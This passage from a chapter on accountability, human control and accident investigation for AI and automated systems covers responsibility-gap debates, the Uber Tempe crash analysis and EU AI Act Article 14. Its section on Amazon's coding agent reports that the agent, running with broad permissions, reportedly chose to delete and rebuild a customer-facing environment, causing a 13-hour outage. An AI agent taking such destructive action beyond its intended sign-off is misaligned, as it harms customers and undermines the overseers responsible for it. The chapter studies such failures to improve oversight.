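The first mismatch could take up a lot of time. The tool leaves about 773 of the month's 1,000 scans unflagged. If a radiologist spent 30 seconds checking each of these for an obvious emergency before reading it properly, that would take about six and a half hours a month. If the hospital hasn't allowed for those hours, radiologists will have to rush other work or skip the checks, and they will still have to answer for any delay.

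The hospital could schedule the time. It could also hold the managers who accepted the cut-off accountable for delays, while the radiologist remained accountable for the diagnosis. That would remove the mismatch only if the managers could change the cut-off and understood what it did.

### Matching control and accountability

Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) turn this idea into a general theory in *Taming artificial intelligence*. They argue that the risks of AI fall when the people accountable for a system also control it, because control lets them prevent harm and accountability gives them a reason to. Being able to press a button without understanding the situation would not count as control in their sense.

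Accountability and control can be mismatched in two ways. Someone may be accountable but have little or no control, like a radiologist who has to answer for a delay caused by a setting they cannot see. Or someone may have control without being accountable, like an engineer who sets the cut-off and never hears what happened to the patients. Both can occur together if the party in control passes accountability to someone else, for instance through a contract that makes the hospital answer for every missed bleed.

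Buyers can also be accountable for things they don't understand. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 paper on the role of human factors research, points out that organisations commissioning an AI system usually have to provide good training data, but may know too little about the technology to judge what makes the data good.

Who should be accountable depends on how far a system learns and changes by itself. If users can understand and correct it, Grote and colleagues would make them accountable for the outcomes and make developers accountable for giving users the means of control. If users can no longer follow the system, developers should become accountable for its use, since they can still freeze it or restrict what it does. Developers may also be unable to predict the most complex systems, but they can limit where those systems operate. For example, they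 could prevent a face-recognition system trained on well-lit photographs from processing dark ones. If senior managers push developers to release a system the developers can't control, the managers should be accountable for it.

Because a system and its uses change, Grote and colleagues propose that developers and users negotiate control and accountability throughout the system's life, starting when they define the problem it should solve. They want both to look for arrangements that benefit both. At the hospital, the radiologists might agree to record diagnoses in a form the developer can use, so that the developer could learn where its tool fails. The developer might agree to display the scores, so that the radiologists could better answer for their decisions.

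Grote and colleagues give the example of a public health agency that worked with researchers on a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool. After long consultation, they chose a model that everyone involved could understand over a much more complex one that was slightly more accurate.

Negotiations may go less well when one side is much more powerful. The theory relies on both sides sharing information, seeing the other's point of view and accepting accountability as a shared norm, but a large developer can refuse all three. Grote and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe how the US road safety regulator struggled to learn exactly how Tesla's Autopilot worked. They hope that powerful companies will give up some control once they see that cooperation reduces their own risks. A hospital with only one possible supplier might not want to depend on the supplier doing so.

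The evidence for the theory is indirect. Grote and colleagues cite research in which accountability caused less stress among people with more autonomy at work. In other studies, feeling accountable made people's decisions less biased only if they understood the biases involved. Both findings suggest that accountability works better when people have some control, but neither concerns harm from AI.

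An experiment could test the central claim by varying control and accountability separately. Some of the hospital's radiologists would see the tool's scores and be able to reorder the list, and others would not. In each group, half would have to explain missed bleeds to the review board. The results would support the claim if, for example, of the 16 bleeds a month that the tool misses, radiologists found 12 with both control and accountability, nine with control alone, and eight with accountability alone or with neither. If accountability alone also raised the number to 12, the extra control would not explain the improvement.

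The radiologists with almost no control or accountability would be an important comparison. Their control and accountability match, but nobody would expect this to make patients safe. The theory therefore has to require enough of both, as well as a match between them.

Testing the proposal about negotiation would take longer. Researchers would have to record who had control and who was accountable at the start of many AI projects, then count the harms that followed. If they waited until after an accident to judge whether control matched accountability, they might find a mismatch every time. They would also need to introduce negotiations in some organisations before others, because well-run organisations may both negotiate better and have fewer accidents anyway.

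### The moral crumple zone

Accountability without control is easiest to see after an accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation, even if nobody intended this. Elish also mentions the 2018 Uber crash, after which the car's safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

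One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water in one of the cooling systems, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened as designed but jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

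The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators and maintenance workers made the accident worse, but objects to blaming only them. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging and kept the reactor running. Workers had orders to test valves in a way that saved time and money, and the control room's designers had left out information that the operators needed. Elish makes a similar argument about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board.

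Two famous accidents can illustrate the pattern but cannot show how common it is. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island also reported systemic problems, so the operators did not take all the blame. To find out whether operators usually take too much of the blame, researchers would need a large set of accidents, an assessment of who controlled what in each, and a separate record of whom the public, employers and courts blamed. Douer and colleagues' interviews at the cheese factory offer a little support for the pattern, since managers there blamed an imagined operator for trusting a very reliable alert.

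At the hospital, only the radiologist read the scan of the patient whose bleed scored 0.8, and the radiologist's name is on the report. To find out who could have shortened the patient's three-hour wait, the review board will also have to question the engineer who set the cut-off and the managers who accepted it. The radiologist might still deserve criticism for dismissing a visible bleed as calcium, because the others' part in the delay doesn't excuse a careless reading.

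### Matthias's responsibility gap

Elish assumes that other people share the responsibility that falls on the operator. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias had already argued that, for some machines, there may be nobody to share it. He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between courses of action.

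Ordinary machines fit this principle. A candle's maker and its buyer both know how a candle should behave. If the buyer burns down the house while using the candle normally, the buyer is responsible, and if the candle explodes, the maker is. In effect, a manufacturer passes control to the operator by providing a manual that describes what the machine will do.

A machine that learns while people use it can change its own rules, so no manual can state exactly what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The building's staff did not tell the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible, and that society must either give up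 such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

Another of his examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells, resembles the hospital's tool. It is used in places that have no senior pathologist. Its programmer has made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it sometimes finds cancer in healthy patients. Matthias argues that the programmer could not fairly be held responsible for these false alarms if everyone knew the system's limits beforehand. He considers having a human expert check every diagnosis, but dismisses this as impossible because the system is meant for places without experts. His argument therefore applies less directly to hospitals like the one in the head-scan case, where a radiologist reads every scan.

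The cancer example also shows a weakness in Matthias's argument. Nobody could predict which healthy patient would get a false alarm, but the programmer chose to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed cancers. Similarly, the engineer who set the head-scan tool's cut-off at 1 could not have known that this patient's bleed would score 0.8, but test results could have shown that the tool would miss about 16 bleeds in every 100. It is fair to hold somebody responsible for accepting that rate. The argument is more convincing for unforeseeable failures in a system that keeps learning after its developer has tested it.

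### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers reply that designers can prevent the gap. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes its central idea from debates about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and many governments wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Nobody had defined the phrase precisely, but having a person present was clearly not enough, since they might only press a button by reflex whenever a light came on.

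Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia may recognise a good reason to act and still be unable to. For people who act through machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replace these requirements with two conditions.

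**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. They give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs showed snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A head-scan tool that raised its scores for the grainy images of portable scanners would fail in the same way, even if it did well in most tests. A tool would also fail to track the hospital's reasons if its cut-off was set as though a missed bleed were nine times as bad as a false alarm, when the hospital considered it 20 times as bad.

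**Tracing** means that people can trace an outcome back to at least one person, involved in designing or using the system, who properly understood what the system could do and their own moral responsibility for it. That person may have made the important choice much earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is responsible for deciding to drink and drive. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they should in an emergency. If the designers made this check impossible, responsibility may trace back to them.

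The tracing condition could fail at the hospital even though everyone there is competent. The engineer knows that the tool misses about 16 bleeds in 100 but may not know that an unflagged scan can wait three hours. The radiologist knows about the wait but may not know the miss rate. Unless someone knows both, nobody can judge whether the arrangement is acceptable. The hospital could give the safety officer both figures and the power to change the cut-off or the order of reading.

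Without that power, the safety officer might become a moral crumple zone, someone the hospital had named in advance to take the blame. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) derive four properties from tracking and tracing. The one that addresses this danger is that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. The others are a defined range of morally significant situations in which the system may operate, compatible representations of the task in people and machine, and clear links between the AI's actions and people who know they are responsible. The researchers, an interdisciplinary group, produced this list by discussion and illustrated it with automated cars and AI-based hiring, but did not test whether systems with these properties cause less harm.

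Tracking leaves open the difficult question of whose reasons count when the people involved have different ones. A radiologist may want every possible bleed flagged, while a manager wants a shorter list. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of those of its user, and accept that people may disagree about whose reasons are relevant. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve a bad purpose.

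Their reply to Matthias therefore depends on designers meeting both conditions, which ensures that someone understands the system well enough to be responsible for it. Companies can still build systems that don't meet these conditions, and Matthias's problem would remain for any harm those systems caused.

### Too many people to hold responsible

Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides philosophers into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them but see little reason to worry, and those who are concerned about them. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), and Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), belong to the first group. Kiener argues that when AI causes harm, too many people are usually responsible.

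Kiener's argument depends on separating blame from the duty to give an answer. Kiener calls a person "strictly answerable" for harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. In an example Kiener borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

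Kiener explains this duty with an idea from John Gardner, a philosopher of law. If a parent has good reason to take the children to the beach but cannot, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver failed to prevent the death, so the next best thing is to answer for it.

If an AI system had been driving the lorry, many people might be answerable, including the engineers who wrote its software, the team that tested it, the designers of its warnings and the person using it. In the head-scan case, the patient's family could ask the engineer, the hospital's managers, the safety officer and the radiologist to explain their parts in the delay.

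This answers only half of Matthias's worry. He describes responsibility as either being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked or being a fair target for reactions such as resentment and praise. Kiener shows how there could be many people who could explain themselves even if none of them deserved resentment, so a family that wanted someone to blame might still find nobody.

Even the claim about explanations is disputed. Other philosophers hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which would exclude the lorry driver, and Kiener admits to having no conclusive argument against them. It is also unclear how remote a cause someone can be and still be answerable. A radiologist whom the developer hired to label training scans may have mislabelled a few small bleeds out of thousands. If that makes the radiologist answerable for every bleed the tool later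 misses, being answerable may mean very little.

For Kiener, the practical difficulty is that so many people are answerable. Each could truthfully explain their own part to the family and refer them to someone else for the rest. The hospital could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand who will speak to the family and requiring the others, including the developer, to keep records of their decisions that this person can use.

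## Tracing a failure through design and operation

Before anyone at the hospital can answer to a patient's family, someone has to find out what happened. Cognitive engineers investigate an accident by reconstructing what each person could see and why their actions made sense to them at the time. They look for the causes of that situation in the interface, the software, the company's management and the regulator's rules.

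### What people knew at the time

An analyst investigating the missed bleed that scored 0.8 would start with the day's records of when the scan arrived, when the radiologist opened it and what was on the screen. For each moment, the analyst would list what the radiologist could see, what they already knew and what else they had to do. Investigators usually assume "local rationality", meaning that people do what seems sensible given their goals, knowledge and attention at the time. If an action looks senseless, the investigator may have overlooked something about the situation. Some people are careless, but an investigator who assumes carelessness from the start may stop looking too soon.

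Hindsight bias makes tracing a failure harder, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1975 study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who read accounts of little-known historical events rated the outcome as more likely if they knew it, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, the share of anaesthetists who called the same care appropriate was roughly 30 percentage points lower when they believed the patient's injury was permanent rather than temporary.

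A hospital review board has the same problem, because its members know there was a bleed before they look at the scan. The board could mix the scan with 50 others and give the set to ten radiologists who don't know about the case. If six also dismiss the faint patch as calcium, the bleed was hard to recognise. This only partly solves the problem, because radiologists who know they are being tested may look more carefully than they would on a busy shift.

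### Two methods for following causes upward

In 1997, Rasmussen proposed drawing an accident as a map, now called an AcciMap. It has six layers: government, regulators, company management, operational management, people's actions and physical events, and finally equipment and surroundings. Rasmussen's reasoning was that people in different layers make decisions separately, often under pressure to save money or effort, and that decisions which each seem reasonable can be dangerous in combination. Analysts differ in the details, but they generally work as follows:

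1. Write down the harmful outcome.
2. List the decisions, events and conditions that contributed to it, and place each in its layer.
3. Draw an arrow from one item to another if the second would probably not have happened without the first.
4. Ask what made each item possible, and continue upward until the evidence runs out.
5. Check the arrows against the records, and look for items whose removal would have prevented several others.

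Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control. Each "controller", which may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, gives instructions to whatever is below it and needs feedback to know whether they are working. The analyst takes five steps:

1. Define the system, the harm and the safety requirements that should have prevented it, and record the events without assigning blame.
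2. Draw the control structure, showing who could direct or limit whom and what information came back.
3. For each controller, establish what it was supposed to do, what it did, and what information, beliefs or pressures explain the difference.
4. Look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication or safeguards that people removed over time.
5. Recommend changes, and assign someone to check whether they work.

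An AcciMap is good at showing how a decision in one layer led to an event in another. CAST makes it easier to notice what was missing, such as a warning that nobody sent. Both depend on the analyst's judgement about what to include, so two careful analysts may draw different diagrams of the same accident.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat alone in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline based on the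 car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, not moving | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, not moving | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | The car leaves a curve |
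| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, not moving | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | | | Vasquez looks up |
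| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

**Classification.** The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and from a typical goal for that type of object, such as following a lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals for pedestrians, although the software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's speed and direction.

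This risk was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had encountered people crossing there, and their training included dummies that crossed the road unexpectedly.

**The delay before braking.** Uber's engineers had programmed the one-second pause so that the software could check whether the danger was real, or the operator could take over. They were worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in about 18 months, although the NTSB did not say that false alarms had caused any of these collisions. The operator got no signal when the pause began. If the software could not prevent a collision within its braking limits, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

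Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. The hardest braking the police found possible on that road would, in theory, have stopped it in about 21 metres. But Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly it could apply the brakes. Within those limits, even immediate braking would probably have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. On this rough calculation, removing the pause alone would not have prevented the collision.

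**The factory braking system.** The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research organisation's test with a dummy also found that the standard car would either stop in time or slow significantly.

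After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands would take priority. The conflict could therefore be solved, but we can't infer from this how difficult it looked before the crash.

**The single operator.** Until autumn 2017, each test car had two people, one watching the road and the other recording unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, with no colleague to notice if they stopped paying attention.

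While the car was moving on public roads that night, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. Records show that a television programme was streaming to her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed she had not. Her lawyers said at a 2023 hearing that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the programme played on her personal phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her personal phone was outside the camera's view.

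An attentive operator might not have seen Herzberg when the radar detected her, because drivers on a curve usually look along their own lane. The NTSB therefore also considered the moment the car left the curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react.

The evidence about visibility could easily lead an investigator to underestimate or overestimate how early a driver would have noticed Herzberg. In the car's video, she appears only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the scene at the same time of night could see much better than the camera. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The driving officer knew somebody would be there, so the test established that Herzberg was visible but not when an ordinary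 driver would have noticed her.

Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video unless someone reported a problem. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked video of Vasquez, who had never been disciplined and had received a performance award. Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

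### Mapping the crash

A simplified AcciMap of the crash might look like this, with question marks where the evidence for a link is weak:

```
GOVERNMENT      Arizona requires no        US safety reports
                safety plan                are voluntary
                       |                          |
                       +------------+-------------+
                                    | (?)
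                                    v
MANAGEMENT           No safety department or plan
                       |                          |
                       v                          v
OPERATIONS      One operator per car;      Volvo braking off;
AND DESIGN      video rarely checked       crossing not predicted
                       |                          |
                       v                          v
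EVENTS          Operator looks down        Car does not brake
                       |                          |
                       +------------+-------------+
                                    v
                       Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph
                                    ^
                                    |
                       Herzberg crosses the road
                                    ^
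                                    | (?)
SURROUNDINGS           Brick path on the median
```

Herzberg's action deserves the same reconstruction as the operator's. She crossed away from a crosswalk, and her blood contained enough methamphetamine to impair her judgement. But the strip between the carriageways had a brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs there forbade people to cross. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Investigators could not establish how Herzberg had reached the strip, so nobody knows whether the bricks influenced her.

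The links from government are also uncertain. Arizona did not ask companies for a safety plan if a person was in the car, and the federal road safety agency let companies choose whether to submit safety reports. Uber might have managed its tests better under stricter rules, or it might have submitted the required documents and changed little.

The central steps of CAST produce a different picture of the same evidence:

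| Controller | What it was supposed to do | What it did | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Predict paths and avoid collisions | Failed to predict Herzberg's path and delayed braking | Its engineers wanted to avoid false alarms and relied on the operator |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over | Looked down for about five seconds | She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving |
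| Supervisors | Make sure operators followed the rules | Rarely checked video | They mostly waited for someone to report a problem |
| Managers | Keep the tests safe | Removed the second operator | The tablet had simplified recording, and they wanted more cars on the road |
| Arizona | Protect the public during tests | Required no safety plan | Its rules relied on someone being able to direct the car |

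The table shows several points where information did not reach higher levels of control. The software did not warn the operator that it kept reclassifying an object ahead. Supervisors had video that would have shown the operator's phone use, but didn't watch it. Arizona did not receive a safety plan, which might have revealed how much Uber depended on one person's attention. Each controller relied on another safeguard without checking whether it worked.

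### What the Board and the courts counted

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving software because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors, most of them at Uber. The criminal case had a much narrower result. In March 2019, a county prosecutor who had taken the case because another office had a conflict of interest found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation (Polk, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the prosecutor's office did not explain its reasons. Prosecutors later charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

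| Human decision | NTSB | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| The operator did not watch the road | Probable cause | Led to her conviction |
| Engineers made no proper provision for people crossing outside crosswalks, and limited emergency braking | Contributing factor, as part of Uber's poor risk assessment | No charge against Uber |
| Uber switched off the Volvo's braking system | Contributing factor, as part of the same poor risk assessment | No charge against Uber |
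| Managers removed the second operator | Finding that this reduced safety | The defence used it to argue for a lighter sentence |
| Supervisors rarely checked video | Contributing factor | No charge against Uber |
| Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk | Contributing factor | Outside the case |
| Arizona did not review plans for tests | Contributing factor | Outside the case |
| The federal agency kept safety reports voluntary | Finding that its process was inadequate | Outside the case |

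These results can both be correct, because the investigators wanted to prevent another crash and the prosecutors had to decide whether a particular defendant had committed a crime. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. Polk also cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company, so that decision could not have taken the finished report into account.

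Some critics think the NTSB was still too hard on the operator. Visual Expert, a website that analyses accidents, argues that the Board's conclusion contradicts its own evidence about how badly people supervise automated cars. The conclusion and the evidence are compatible, since a failure can be both predictable and a cause of the crash. But naming one probable cause and several contributing factors ranks them, and readers may take the ranking as a verdict. LAist, for instance, reported that the Board had found that the operator's failure was the "main cause". Vasquez could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone even if the full report traces the crash to many causes.

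### Amazon's coding agent

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud computing service went down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes to it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the agent had decided to delete the system's environment and rebuild it. Amazon blamed "user error" and said an employee's access settings had been too broad.

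TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon wrote an internal report but never published it. The public evidence is therefore mainly anonymous accounts and company statements. This evidence is much weaker than the second-by-second data from Tempe, but it is enough to show where an investigator should look.

An investigator would begin with what the engineer could see. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports Amazon's statement that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that this employee had broader permissions than expected. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes an unnamed source as saying that engineers let the agent fix a problem "without intervention". Neither statement establishes whether the word "delete" appeared on anyone's screen. If it did and the engineer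 approved the deletion, the case would resemble the weak approvals common among programmers. If it didn't, the engineer had no opportunity to refuse that step.

The next step is to find who arranged those permissions. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, reports that Kiro normally needed two people to sign off on a change, but had its operator's permissions, which were too broad because of a human error. The Decoder reports that Amazon made peer review mandatory only after the failures. Both reports could be true if the operator's permissions let the agent bypass the usual sign-off. In that case, the relevant decisions include giving the agent the same access as its user and not requiring a second person to check how it used that access.

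Engadget reported that managers had set a target for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week. The target might have made engineers more willing to give this job to an agent, but nobody has shown that it did. An investigator would have to ask the engineers why they used Kiro that day and what would have happened if they hadn't.

Amazon argued that the agent's involvement was a coincidence, because the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* replied that an agent made this mistake, even if a person could have made it too. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have stopped either a person or an agent from deleting the environment, but the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. To find out why it happened, an investigator would need the engineer's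 instruction, the agent's log and evidence of whether engineers with the same access ever chose to delete the whole environment.

"User error" can also describe a failure of design. After a separate series of incidents in 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Amazon as saying that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". Amazon's own account therefore involves the systems' designers as well as the user. Internal documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in those incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. To determine whether the deletion corrected a mistake or concealed a cause, an outside investigator would need both versions of the documents and the evidence behind them.

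### Does explaining an action excuse it?

When an accident has many causes, each person involved can blame the other causes. Tiffany Brady, the prosecutor at the Tempe hearing, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. An explanation that includes Uber's staffing and Arizona's rules as well as her phone might seem to remove that duty.

The usual reply is that explaining an action and judging it are separate tasks. An investigator can find out why an operator stopped watching the road without saying that it was acceptable. The explanation is also useful for prevention, because dismissing one operator would leave the next one alone in the same car, with the same software and the same unwatched camera. Uber later added a second operator and a camera system that warns when the driver looks away, and these measures could protect pedestrians however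 Vasquez is judged.

This reply works when investigators are deciding what to change. It is less convincing when someone uses their findings to decide what a person deserves, because the same facts matter to both questions. If hardly anyone could have stayed attentive in that job, it would be unfair to blame Vasquez for letting her mind wander. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. But the programme began streaming at 9:16 p.m., before the car reached a public road. Complacency from earlier trips might explain why that seemed safe to her, but this was more than a momentary lapse in attention.

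Comparing her with other operators would help show how much her own choice mattered. The more common phone use was among them, the more the problem would lie in the job or its supervision. Uber caught 18 others, but it checked so rarely that nobody knows how many it missed.

Investigators also use judgement in deciding where to stop. Rasmussen observed that they tend to stop at a cause that looks familiar and they know how to fix. A prosecutor may stop at a person who broke a law, and an engineer at a part that needs redesigning. The NTSB traced the causes as far as state and federal regulators, but it could have continued to the investors who wanted results or the politicians who wanted the industry in Arizona. Any stopping point leaves some people out, so investigators should explain why they chose it.

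Investigators should also apply the same standard to people at every level. If they reconstruct the operator's reasons with sympathy, they shouldn't treat her managers as simply negligent. The managers also had reasons, because the tablet had simplified the second operator's job and the tests seemed to be going well. Once an investigator has explained everyone's decisions, somebody still has to judge how much care each person owed to people like Herzberg.

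In the letter, Polk asked for an expert to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". Lighting tests and studies of how drivers look at a road can help establish what that person would have seen, but what they should have seen also depends on how closely someone in that seat had a duty to watch, and on whether Uber had given them a realistic chance of doing so.

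## How the law treats the degree of human involvement

Overseers can realistically catch a machine's mistakes only if the people who build and run the system make that possible. Regulators can require them to do so in advance, and courts can hold someone liable when the failure to do so leads to harm. In both cases, someone has to decide how much human involvement is enough, and the rules seldom specify a number. Cognitive engineers could measure much of what the rules leave vague.

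### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those in medical devices, recruitment and policing. Under Article 14(1), the provider (the Act's term for the developer) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim, under Article 14(2), is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

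Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column suggests how an evaluator could check each ability at the hospital.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Simulate a rise in missed bleeds and time how long the safety officer takes to notice |
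| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Plant wrong flags and compare radiologists' accuracy with and without them |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Ask how likely bleeding is after a flag (the right answer is 37%, or 84 of 227) |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Record whether rejecting a flag changes anything for the patient |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switch the tool off during a shift and check that no scan drops out of the queue |

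Article 14(5) is the only clause that specifies a number of people. If a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some police and border work is exempt. The benefit of a second check depends on how independent it is of the first. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, two independent checkers would both confirm 4%. If the same poor photograph misleads them both, the figure could be close to 20%.

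Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This last requirement overlaps with the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Authority contributes to causal power, and competence and training contribute to epistemic access. Support could include enough time and rest, but the article doesn't specify either. The article also has no equivalent of their condition of fitting intentions, so it wouldn't stop a hospital from paying radiologists by the scan.

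A larger weakness is that providers must enable oversight but don't have to show that it works. A provider might try to satisfy clause (b) by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, but the physicians in the ChatGPT trial remained susceptible to planted errors even after a 20-hour course. To find out whether overseers could resist wrong advice, a regulator would have to ask for test results.

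Chiodo and colleagues also object that the Act relies on overseers to protect people's rights without specifying an arrangement that would let them do so. A loan officer who sees only a credit score can't tell whether the model misused an applicant's postcode. The officer has a better chance if the system asks whether the postcode is relevant. Chiodo and colleagues therefore want the law to require at least endpoint action, in which a person completes the decision, and ideally involved interaction, in which the person answers questions along the way. They accept that more interaction isn't always better, since a car that had to consult its driver before an emergency stop would be more dangerous.

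### When the oversight rules apply

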